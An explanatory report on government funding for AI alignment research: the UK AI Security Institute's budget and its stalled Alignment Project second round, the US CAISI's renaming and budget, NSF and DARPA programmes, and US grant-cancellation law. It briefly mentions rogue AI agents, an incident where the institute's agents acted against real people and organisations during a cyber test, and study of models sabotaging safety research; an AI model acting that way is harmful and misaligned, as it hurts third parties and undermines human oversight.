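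None of the £120 million is publicly set aside for outside grants. The "research" in the Treasury's description could mean work by the institute's own staff, universities or both. Elsewhere in the package, the Treasury did specify money for outsiders, listing a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cyber security companies and a £15 million prize for useful AI products. It listed nothing similar for academic alignment research, which suggests that ministers hadn't promised any money for it, although the institute may be free to spend some of the increase that way.

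The institute could afford to repeat the whole first round of the Alignment Project without help from companies or charities. Doing so would use less than a quarter of the £120 million. But the institute will also need money for other work, such as testing new models, which takes computing power and well-paid engineers and is the work ministers mention most.

The government also funds more AI security work outside the institute than it did. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, counts at least £415 million for AI security initiatives, so the institute received under a third. Professional Security lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, the kind of failure that alignment research tries to prevent. A government worried about such incidents can now fund several kinds of work, of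 which long-term research is the slowest to show results.

### A promise without a budget

The institute looks fortunate compared with the planned Edinburgh exascale computer, which would have been able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The Conservatives had announced the computer without securing the money in a budget, and Labour cancelled it in 2024, soon after taking office. A year later, the spending review included up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

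Sunak's promise to the institute was not secure either, so the lack of a long-term budget can't fully explain the different outcomes. Size probably mattered too. Cancelling an unbuilt computer saves hundreds of millions of pounds, whereas closing the institute would have saved tens of millions a year and meant dismissing scientists the government had only just persuaded to join. The systemic grants were smaller still. Keeping Donelan's £8.5 million scheme would cost Labour less than 2% of what it later offered Edinburgh.

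The computer's revival also shows that a cancelled project can return once a spending review provides the money. A research grant is harder to revive after a year because, unlike a building site, a postdoctoral researcher whose contract has ended will usually have found another job.

The second phase of the systemic grants was a similar promise on a much smaller scale. The government had announced a total but signed grants for less than half of it. Nobody had a contract for the remaining £4.5 million, so the government did not need to cancel it.

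### What the change of prime minister can show

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 (WXXI News, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*, 2026). Keir Starmer had resigned as Labour leader on 22 June, after poor local election results, and Burnham won the leadership without a general election. The institute's budget then rose within about three months.

This is reasonable evidence that the institute didn't depend on Starmer, Kyle, Reeves or the other ministers who had backed it. The new chancellor could have reopened the 2025 settlement to pay for Burnham's cost-of-living plans, but added to it instead. The institute had also lost its usual advocate in negotiations with the Treasury, because Burnham had abolished its department.

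The package is much weaker evidence that Burnham values alignment research more than Starmer did, because Starmer might well have done the same given what happened before the Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also reported that governments and companies had shut down websites on 22 October, two days before the announcement, after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdowns probably came too late to affect the size of the package, but the earlier incidents could have affected it. techUK had also asked for more money for the institute in its Budget submission.

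A change of leader within one party also does not test whether the opposition would keep the spending. Burnham inherited Starmer's majority in Parliament and Reeves's four-year settlement, and kept the same AI minister. The change from Sunak to Starmer in 2024 was a better test, and Labour showed it was willing to cancel Conservative projects when it cancelled the exascale computer. But the 2024 change tested only whether the institute and its systemic grants would survive, because those grants were its only publicly known grant scheme at the time.

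The Alignment Project may face a change of governing party around 2029, when the next general election is expected. The 2025 settlement runs to March 2030, so a new government could take office with most of a year of the institute's planned budget left, and would soon have to decide how much to give the institute after that.

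## What happened to the Alignment Project's second round?

The UK institute had promised a second round for summer 2026, but it did not open, and the institute hasn't explained why. By mid-November it had not announced a replacement. No single cause stands out, but the first round probably left the institute with many projects to supervise and little partner money for new ones.

### The first round

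The AI Security Institute opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and gave researchers six weeks to submit a short expression of interest. It received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute's earlier Challenge Fund had attracted just over a hundred applications in three months, according to *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*.

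The institute shortlisted 101 proposals. Each team then spent three or four weeks improving its plan and budget with a research sponsor from the institute's staff. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria. Sixty projects in eight countries won funding, about one in 13 applications and well over half of the shortlist. The winners included LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system designed to have little agency of its own, and a Stanford team trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.

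The institute announced the awards about three months later than planned, though it may have told the winners privately in the meantime.

### Was the £27 million available or awarded?

Official sources support both readings. In February 2026 the UK government described over £27 million as "now available". In June the AI Security Institute still called the project a fund of that size, but by August it stated on the website that it had awarded over £27 million to "over 60 projects" in the first round.

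The simplest way to reconcile these is that the pot was £27 million in February and the funders had committed most or all of it by August. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* supports this, because the company said its $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) would fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted "in the current round". The change from 60 projects to "over 60" may reflect a few late awards or just looser wording.

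Some of the £27 million may not be cash, though. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) listed £5 million of Amazon cloud credits separately from the grants. If the total includes those credits, the average project received about £370,000 in cash, not £450,000.

Some of the funding may also depend on later decisions. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) reported on four projects backed by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a partner in the fund. Each gets C$165,000 for one year and may be extended for a second. The total is C$660,000, or C$1.32 million if CIFAR extends all four. Neither figure matches the C$1 million in the headline.

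So most of the £27 million has probably been awarded, but researchers can't count on all of it yet. It also means the extra £12 million announced in February went largely to the first round, so a second round would have needed new money.

### From "this summer" to "unlikely"

The AI Security Institute planned for more than one round from the start, heading its 2025 timetable "Round 1". In March 2026 it still expected to reopen applications that summer, but by mid-August the website carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

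That notice might still have allowed a smaller scheme, or one without the coalition, since neither would necessarily count as "similar", and the AI Security Institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. But no such scheme had appeared by late 2026. *Updates on AISI's work* lists about three dozen posts between the February awards and late October, and none announces a call for proposals. In October the institute was advertising eight vacancies, none for someone to run grants. The vacancies are weak evidence, because a government body can fill administrative posts from elsewhere in the civil service.

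A second round in 2026 is very unlikely this late in the year. One in 2027 is still quite possible, especially after the October increase in the institute's budget.

### Why didn't it reopen?

Without a published reason, outsiders can only compare explanations with what the institute has done. Five are worth considering, roughly in order of plausibility.

The first possible explanation is administrative load. AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, most of whom don't work on alignment, and the first round produced about one shortlisted proposal for each of them. AISI also told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsor after the awards, which would mean 720 calls a year for 60 projects if AISI sponsors them all. Opening a second round in the summer would have brought in hundreds of new proposals while the same people were supervising the first projects.

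The institute already knew how many people had applied when it promised a second round, so workload can explain the change of plan only if supervising the projects proved harder than expected or there were fewer people to do it.

A shortage of money from partners is about as plausible an explanation. OpenAI gave its money for the first round, and other partners may have done the same. The institute could have paid for a £15 million round alone, but this would have taken a quarter of the £60 million planned for the year, and in August it did not yet have the October increase. The website listed the same 16 backers in August as in June, but this is only weak evidence that none had withdrawn, since a fund would normally keep crediting past donors.

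A shift towards testing and cyber work is harder to establish. Most of the institute's posts since February are about these subjects, but so were most of its posts before the fund existed. Roughly a quarter of the newer posts deal with misbehaving models or human oversight, including a study of whether models would sabotage safety research, so the institute has not lost interest in alignment.

The AI Security Institute may, however, prefer to do more of the work itself. Its *Expression of Interest- Red Team* describes a team that looks for misalignment in the most advanced models, and the institute was hiring for that team in October. The team needs the same kind of scientist who would otherwise sponsor grants. The institute also had to investigate an incident in which its AI agents acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test. It disclosed the incident between late July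 and late September, possibly after it had decided against a second round.

Staff departures could have contributed. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist who spoke for the fund at its launch, has since left. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls gradually moving towards spending about 20% of the time on alignment and 80% on advising across the institute. Others therefore probably ran the fund day to day, although losing a well-known scientist could still make it harder to attract partners.

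Growth in charitable funding is the least convincing of the five explanations. Charities already belonged to the coalition, so if they had more to give, they could have paid for a second round. The field also seems able to use more money than it has. The institute had just turned down more than 700 applications, including 41 it had helped to improve, though many of the others may have been weak.

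Internal records would settle most of these questions, and a freedom of information request might reach some of them.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative load | Late reviews or payments on first-round projects | Sponsors with time to spare in mid-2026 |
| Partners' budgets | A partner declining to contribute again | Unspent pledges meant for a second round |
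| Shift to testing and cyber | Grant or alignment staff moving to testing before August | A stable grants budget and team |
| Staff departures | Resignations from the alignment or grants team before August | The same team still in post when the institute decided |
| Charitable funding | Internal advice that other funders had filled the gap | Strong shortlisted proposals still without money |

It is unclear whether the change of prime minister led to the decision. The notice was on the website less than four weeks after the change, but the institute could have made the decision at any time after March, and there is no public record of a minister taking part in it. The reorganisation that came with the new government might have slowed approvals, which would be an administrative problem rather than a political choice about alignment.

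### What a missed round costs researchers

AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise and resubmit their proposals in a later round. Those it rejected at the first stage received no individual feedback, so they had little to guide a revision. The 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded probably lost more, because they had a detailed plan and budget ready to revise. They can take these to another funder, but may need to adapt them because they were written for the Alignment Project.

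The institute had previously encouraged researchers who failed to win a systemic safety grant or a Challenge Fund grant to try its next scheme, the Alignment Project. In August 2026 it could only ask researchers to check its grants page.

The delay is longer than "unlikely in 2026" suggests, because the first round took almost seven months from opening to awards. On the same timetable, a round opening in July 2026 would have produced awards in February 2027, while one opening in July 2027 would produce them in February 2028. In the latter case, someone who applied unsuccessfully in September 2025 would have waited nearly two and a half years for the next awards.

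For teams that already have a grant, the effect depends on its length. If a project started in March 2026:

- A six-month award ended in September 2026. The team would have faced a gap of about five months even if the second round had opened on time, and now faces about 17.
- A one-year award ends in March 2027, just after a second round would have made its awards. The missed round turns an almost seamless renewal into a gap of about 11 months.
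- A two-year award ends in March 2028, so a round in summer 2027 could still pay out in time.

Missing one year is therefore worst for projects whose awards last about a year. Researchers on one-year contracts will start looking for other jobs well before the money runs out, though August was at least early enough to warn them.

Existing grantees would have had to compete again in a second round, and AISI wanted proposals that went beyond incremental improvements to existing work, which could have counted against projects asking to continue. The four Canadian teams may still receive their second year of funding whether or not AISI opens another call. Teams elsewhere can ask for additional funding if they provide a budget and an impact assessment, but AISI warned that this was not guaranteed.

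### Why the first-round awards continue

The August notice applied only to new applications, and the first-round grant agreements do not depend on the fund reopening. The institute only had to keep the application form closed to end the programme, whereas cancelling the existing awards would require the funders to write to each team, observe any notice period and deal with complaints.

Closing the fund to new applicants also doesn't reduce spending on the grants already made. If some of those grants last two years, the funders will still be paying for them into 2028.

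Existing projects could still lose expert advice, which the agreements may not protect. The institute offered grantees an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project. If that person leaves or moves to testing, the team may get less help than it expected, even if every payment arrives on time.

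## Did the US institute's new name and mandate affect research grants?

The new name probably cost academic alignment researchers very little grant money, because the US institute has never given out much. It mainly tests AI models, writes guidance and works with partners who pay their own costs. American academics' federal money for AI safety has mostly come from the National Science Foundation (NSF) or from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and neither depends on the institute's budget. The proposed cuts to NSF threaten this research more than anything that has happened at the institute.

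### Where the institute's money goes

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a strategy for what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024) lists the institute's tasks as testing advanced models, developing guidelines for evaluating them, and performing and coordinating technical research. Coordinating research could eventually have included paying universities to do it, but the institute's total budget was about $10 million a year, less than a third of what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

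The latest budget plans do not suggest a move into grants either. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests an extra $16.05 million for US CAISI, of which only $0.83 million, about 5%, is listed under grants. Pay and benefits for 34 new posts would take $5.1 million, and research contracts would take $3.0 million, some of which could reach universities. Most of the rest would go on services, communications and equipment.

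NIST proposes to measure the results by counting published reports on frontier models: eight in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it. An agency planning a grant programme would probably count awards as well. Even counting reports is now a problem, because the administration stopped US CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

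Many outside researchers have dealt with the institute through a consortium. NIST asks each organisation it accepts to sign a cooperative research and development agreement. Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but it can't pay the partner. Universities therefore had no consortium grants to lose when the terms changed.

NIST does award research grants through other programmes, and one of these was more clearly interrupted. Its general call for measurement science was due to stay open until March 2026, but NIST closed it on 13 May 2025, according to a copy of the notice on Granted AI. That was three weeks before the institute was renamed. A later call, with awards of $10,000 to $500,000 a year, closed in September 2026. Few alignment teams will have relied on this money, since the programme covers measurement of all kinds.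 The early closure seems to have had more to do with the general shrinking of NIST, which had lost about 420 staff by May 2025, than with a decision about AI safety.

### From safety to adoption

The mandate changed a great deal on paper. The 2024 strategy covered risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", as ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) put it, and started from the principle that beneficial AI depends on AI safety. In March 2026, NIST (2026) gave US CAISI five focus areas:

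- spreading AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The new list omits public safety and individual rights, and two of its five items concern security. Research on whether a model does what its developers intend could still count as supporting secure deployment, but someone would have to argue that it does.

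NIST began changing the terms for its partners before the institute was renamed. Will Knight of Wired reported in March 2025 that the agency had sent consortium members a revised agreement. In it, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from. The consortium now concentrates on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

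Any harm to alignment researchers from these changes is probably indirect. A professor with an NSF grant could continue the same project, but might lose a way to get the results into federal guidance, or might leave the word "safety" out of the next proposal. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Fairness researchers had more to lose, because the old agreement had invited work on discrimination by AI models.

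The institute's daily work seems to have changed less than its documents. Two people familiar with its role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI. Jay Obernolte, who wants to write the institute into law, said at a hearing that it had kept "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But he had an interest in stressing continuity. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted the institute to concentrate on standards, which would leave less room for research on how models behave.

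In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and NIST's director became acting head. Testing can continue through that kind of turnover, but it would be a bad time to set up a grant programme that needs several years of steady management.

### Ten, twenty or a hundred million dollars

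US CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. The text accompanying the 2026 appropriation, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement but gives US CAISI "up to" $10 million.

The institute also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan brings the institute's budget to about $15 million this year and explains why published budget figures differ. A two-year loan would be a poor basis for research grants, which often last longer.

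For fiscal 2027 the administration wants to raise the institute's budget from $11 million to $27 million. (*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, probably because of rounding.) The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, although much of the cut comes from removing one-off projects that members of Congress had added. The House's version would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, 14% less than in 2026. Unless Congress provides more money, any increase for US CAISI would have to come from other NIST research.

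Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, includes $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. He introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. He had offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million but withdrew it.

There are two explanations for why the bill did not set a higher figure. Obernolte told the committee that nobody could yet know how much the institute needed. According to Transformer, a procedural rule stops a bill like this from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Both could be true. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress, which suggests that procedure mattered.

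Even an authorisation of $100 million would only have permitted spending, and Congress can appropriate far less than it authorises. For fiscal 2027, Congress has authorised $18.9 billion for NSF. The president asked for $4.0 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), and the House spending bill contains $7.0 billion. If Congress funded H.R. 9363 in the same proportion as the House bill funds NSF, $20 million would become about $7.5 million, less than the institute gets now.

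Congress has funded the institute for three years without an authorisation, so H.R. 9363 would mainly add legal protection. A future administration could rename or reorganise the institute while it exists only by executive decision, but if the bill passed, abolishing the institute would require Congress to repeal the law. The bill would make the institute more durable but would not create any grants.

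The bill will probably lapse. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. This Congress ends in early January, and any bill that hasn't become law by then has to start again. The same thing happened in 2024, when the House and Senate each had a bill to authorise the institute and neither became law. A group of senators introduced a new version of the Senate bill in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

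The prospects for 2027 look better. The committee voted unanimously, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Kratsios has also told Congress that the institute could use more resources, mainly to recruit people for testing.

The government is running on a stopgap funding law that expires on 11 December, so US CAISI is probably still operating on roughly last year's budget. Congress may well pass another stopgap instead of full-year bills.

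### The NSF programme that paid for safety research

The nearest American equivalent to the Alignment Project was NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. NSF launched it in 2023 with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was to provide $5 million of the $20 million planned over two years. Applicants had to define safety for their system and show, through mathematics or experiments, that the system met the definition.

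In October 2023 NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million. They included work on safe reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error without letting it do damage) and on generative AI. The awards averaged about $1 million, roughly twice the average Alignment Project grant. NSF awards of this kind usually run for three years or more.

NSF's call for safety research proposals had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. The programme stopped taking applications a year before Donald Trump returned to office and 17 months before the institute was renamed, so neither event closed it. They could only have affected whether NSF opened a successor, which would have needed a new call and perhaps more money from Open Philanthropy. The House Science Committee's summary of NSF's plans for 2027 does not mention a successor, but it gives only a total for AI, $655.2 million,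 which could include a small safety programme.

Without a dedicated call, safety researchers have to compete in NSF's general programmes, where their chances may soon get worse. NSF estimates that it would fund 7% of competitive proposals under the president's budget request, compared with 18% now. Many good proposals would be rejected. Even in 2021, when money was much less tight, NSF's director said the agency could fund only half of the proposals that deserved it.

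Congress is unlikely to cut NSF's budget as deeply as the president requested. The House bill would reduce it by 20%, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), compared with nearly 55% in the president's request. If the grant success rate fell by the same proportion as the House cut, it would be about 14%. It could fall further, because NSF has to pay for existing multi-year awards before it makes new ones.

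AI is one of NSF's priority areas, but the request would reduce its funding too. The administration also wants to abolish NSF's directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences, which is a separate problem for economists and psychologists who work on alignment. The House bill neither supports nor rejects this plan. An American economist doing the kind of work that the Alignment Project funds at Yale and MIT might therefore have no obvious part of NSF to apply to, however much the government spends on AI.

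These figures concern new awards. NSF also cancelled many existing grants in 2025, which had nothing to do with the renaming of the institute.

### DARPA's programmes

DARPA pays companies and universities mainly through contracts and similar agreements. It hires managers for a few years at a time, and each runs programmes with a planned end, so the end of a programme is weak evidence that the agency has lost interest in the topic.

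Several of DARPA's programmes overlap with alignment research. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which ended in 2024, developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model, such as a pattern on a vehicle that makes an image classifier mistake the vehicle for something else. AI Quantified, which began in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and can't do. DARPA's programme on explainable AI ended in 2021.

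New calls for proposals followed after January 2025. The SABER programme set out to build a specialist team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses before an enemy does. In early 2026 DARPA invited proposals for CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can check how a system reached its conclusions. CLARA offered up to $2 million per project, more than the Alignment Project's upper limit of £1 million.

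However, most of this work is only loosely related to the main concerns of alignment researchers. DARPA wants a drone's vision system to keep working when someone tries to confuse it, while an alignment researcher is more likely to ask whether a capable language model will behave as well unobserved as it does in a test. Some methods serve both purposes, but a team that turns to DARPA for funding may end up studying a different kind of system.

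### Interpretability and control in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a section that closely reflects alignment researchers' concerns. It says that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to use in defence. It recommends that DARPA lead a new programme, with US CAISI and NSF, on interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), control and robustness. The plan also proposes prioritising these subjects in the next national AI research strategy and inviting academics to a hackathon to test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

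This is good evidence that the administration objects to the word "safety" more than to the research. But the plan had no budget, so its recommendations depended on agencies finding the money.

NIST's 2027 budget request cites the Action Plan as the reason for expanding US CAISI, but sets aside none of the increase for interpretability or control. Rapid testing would get $11 million, and the other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations that promote AI which "protects free speech and American values". Staff could presumably still spend some of their time on interpretability or control. DARPA's share of a joint programme would come from the defence budget, so such a programme can't be ruled out from NIST's figures alone.

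Larger sums have gone to using AI in science. In July 2025 Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems, and gave the agency that looks after nuclear weapons $115 million to speed up its work with AI. A year later the government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, even as Kratsios said total research funding would fall (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). This kind of spending helps a biologist who uses AI to design proteins, but probably not someone studying why models deceive their users.

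Members of Congress have shown some interest in filling the gap. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), House members asked for more money for NIST's AI work and listed interpretability first among the technical subjects. The Science Committee amended H.R. 9363 to include research on interpretability and to have US CAISI study trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Both amendments passed by voice vote, but they will take effect only if the bill becomes law.

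### Did the topics survive under other labels?

Some did, particularly those with a military use.

| Topic | Earlier label | Label since 2025 | Federal support since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | AI safety | National security | US CAISI's own staff, with an increase requested |
| Robustness to attack | Safety, robustness | Security | DARPA's SABER |
| Guarantees about behaviour | Safe learning-enabled systems | High-assurance AI | DARPA's CLARA |
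| Interpretability | Safety, explainable AI | Interpretability | In the Action Plan and H.R. 9363, with no separate sum in NIST's request |
| Control of advanced AI | AI safety | Control | In the Action Plan, with no separate sum in NIST's request |
| Fairness | Responsible AI | None | NIST removed it from the consortium's terms |

Testing and robustness were probably always going to do well, because any government that buys AI for its armed forces needs to know how the systems fail. Interpretability has kept its name and has supporters in both parties, so it is the most likely of the remaining topics to get a new programme if Congress has money to spend. Control also has official backing, but it has a shorter history as an academic field and fewer people lobbying for it.

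Much of the support has also moved from open research grants to work inside government or under defence contracts. NSF lets academics choose their own questions and publish the results. A defence contract may restrict publication or the hiring of foreign researchers, and US CAISI's staff can't publish without the administration's permission. An American academic who wants to study unintended goals in language models probably has to seek money from NSF's general programmes, private funders, or a foreign fund such as the Alignment Project when it is open.

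## Can the US government cancel a research grant it has already awarded?

The US government can usually cancel a research grant it has already awarded. In 2025 NSF ended more than 1,700 grants partway through. A university can sue for money it is owed, but since August 2025 it has been hard to get a judge to restore a grant unless the agency cancelled it to suppress a point of view. Few alignment grants are likely to fit that exception.

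### How new priorities reach an old grant

A federal agency may cancel a grant under the award's own terms, including when the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". This power comes from 2 CFR 200.340, part of the guidance on federal grants from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. The current text is in *§ 200.340 Termination* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

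The rule affects a particular grant in four steps.

1. OMB writes the guidance, which doesn't bind universities by itself.
2. Each agency adopts the guidance through its own regulations, as National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026) explains.
3. The agency writes the grounds for termination into the award, and the university accepts them with the money. The rule requires the agency to state them "clearly and unambiguously".
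4. The agency decides that the award no longer serves its priorities and sends a termination letter.

The third step used to matter less. OMB added the wording about priorities in August 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination* (2023), a change of priorities was still a ground for termination in its own right. A 2024 revision tied that ground to the terms of the award, so a university can now argue that its agreement never included it.

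The words "no longer" are also ambiguous. A project can stop serving an agency's priorities because the researchers have departed from the plan, or because new officials have different priorities. NSF acted on the second reading when it published new priorities on 18 April 2025 and cancelled grants that didn't match them.

### What the August 2025 order changed

In the executive order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (White House, 2025), Trump told agencies to allow "immediate" termination for convenience in all future discretionary grants and, as far as the law allows, in existing ones. He signed it on 7 August 2025, after most of that year's NSF terminations, so it can't have authorised those and mainly affects later cancellations. The UK's alignment grants already have a termination for convenience clause, but it requires 30 working days' notice.

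Political appointees must also review awards every year for consistency with agency priorities. New agreements should, where practicable, require universities to get approval each time they draw money for a project and to explain in writing what the money is for. An agency could use this approval power to slow a grant without cancelling it.

The order would hardly have been necessary if existing agreements had clearly allowed terminations of this kind. One legal analysis on Mondaq took it as an admission that most of them didn't, which goes a little too far, because Trump also gave agencies the option of clarifying that their terms already did.

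In May 2026 OMB proposed to write much of this into a binding regulation. The rule would end universities' right to appeal discretionary terminations to the agency and let agencies suspend awards for up to 90 days (Mondaq, *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards*, 2026). Congress then blocked the rule until 11 December through a stopgap funding law (Zhang, *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*, 2026).

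Some agencies tried to make similar changes on their own. In early November, more than 100 organisations complained to Congress about this and named NSF as one of the agencies, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). Later that month, NSF dropped its plan to make grants easier to cancel (Knott, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*, 2026).

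This reprieve for NSF grantees may be short. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB is preparing for another stopgap funding bill, to 31 March. If Congress extends the funding but not the block, OMB could issue its rule this winter. Meanwhile, agencies can still cancel grants under existing terms, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) points out.

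### Full funding and yearly instalments

NSF commits the whole sum for a standard grant at the start. For a continuing grant, it commits the money in instalments, usually yearly. In both cases the university draws the money as it spends it, so even with a standard grant it doesn't receive all the cash up front.

Suppose a university wins $900,000 for three years and spends $300,000 a year. The table gives the total it would receive in four situations.

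| What happens | Funded in full | Yearly instalments |
|---|---|---|
| The project runs to the end | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| After a year, the agency stops committing new money but cancels nothing | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| The agency cancels the grant after 18 months and the university recovers nothing more | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| The agency cancels the grant after 18 months and the university recovers everything committed so far | $900,000 | $600,000 |

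The grant paid in instalments is at greater risk, mainly because of the second row. An agency that is short of money or no longer interested in the topic can end the project by not sending the next instalment. Since the agency doesn't have to cancel anything, the university may have little to challenge in court. The last row is optimistic for both kinds of grant, because a court could well award less than the full commitment.

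Paying in instalments also gives the agency more chances to change the terms. Trump's order requires agencies to add the new termination clause whenever they amend a grant, and releasing another year's money normally involves an amendment. A continuing grant from 2024 could therefore gain the clause in 2026. A fully funded grant might end without the clause, unless the university asked for a change such as a later end date.

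Full funding makes it harder for other applicants to win grants, at least for a while. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, began paying for all years of some grants up front in 2025. *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Wesleyan Argus, reports that NIH made 24% fewer new grants that fiscal year and that success rates fell to 13%.

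Some of that fall was probably temporary. An agency with $9 million a year can start ten of these $900,000 grants each year under either system. But in the first year after a switch to full funding, it still owes $6 million in instalments on 20 older grants, which leaves enough for only three new ones. By the third year it can start ten again.

### The National Science Foundation's terminations in 2025

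By late May 2025, NSF had reported terminating over 1,700 grants, nearly 200 of them at Harvard (AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025)). Grant Witness, a largely volunteer project, tracks cancelled grants through government databases and reports from researchers. At the end of August, it listed 1,552 NSF grants as cancelled, with about $860 million unspent, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*. It listed another 417 as "possibly reinstated" after appeals, settlements or court orders. On those figures, researchers may have got back about a fifth of the grants NSF had cancelled.

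It is harder to say how many grants have been restored since. Scott (2026), in *NSF grant data update*, estimated that grants still cancelled in June 2026 had $762 million unspent. The drop from $860 million doesn't measure restorations, because Grant Witness had changed its estimation method and NSF had begun a new round of terminations. NSF had not updated its public list since June 2025.

Education research lost the most. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* breaks down 1,043 terminated grants by directorate, as NSF calls its main subject divisions. That total is well below 1,700, so each directorate's share is more useful than its number of grants.

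| NSF directorate | Grants terminated | Value |
|---|---|---|
| STEM education | 417 | $322.7m |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 266 | $77.6m |
| Engineering | 94 | $33.5m |
| Computing | 85 | $44.6m |
| All others | 181 | $137.9m |

NSF found many of these grants through keyword searches. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the main appeal over the terminations, the Ninth Circuit judges thought NSF had probably searched for words such as "equity", "diversity", "inclusion" and "justice". The searches produced some strange results. Lawyers for the researchers said that NSF had cancelled a project on how the diversity of leaves affects aquatic insects, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

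NSF also received lists of grants from outside the agency. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages from April and May 2025 involving members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, who were working at NSF. One of them, Zachary Terrell, wrote that the White House had just sent a list of grants on misinformation to terminate. Terrell also passed on a list from the Florida governor's office. NSF staff found that two of the 12 NSF awards on the Florida list were still active.

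Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told Congress that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds. After the messages came out, a White House spokesperson said Kratsios had been speaking only for the science policy office. The spokesperson also said DOGE had given agencies guidance on "retrospective, one-time grants" in line with Trump's order on diversity programmes.

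### Were AI safety grants among them?

No count is available of terminated grants on AI safety, robustness or interpretability. Grant Witness breaks its totals down only by directorate, so a count by topic would require searching individual awards. The 85 computing grants, about 8% of the 1,043, could include many alignment projects or none. Alignment researchers may also have held grants from other directorates, such as engineering.

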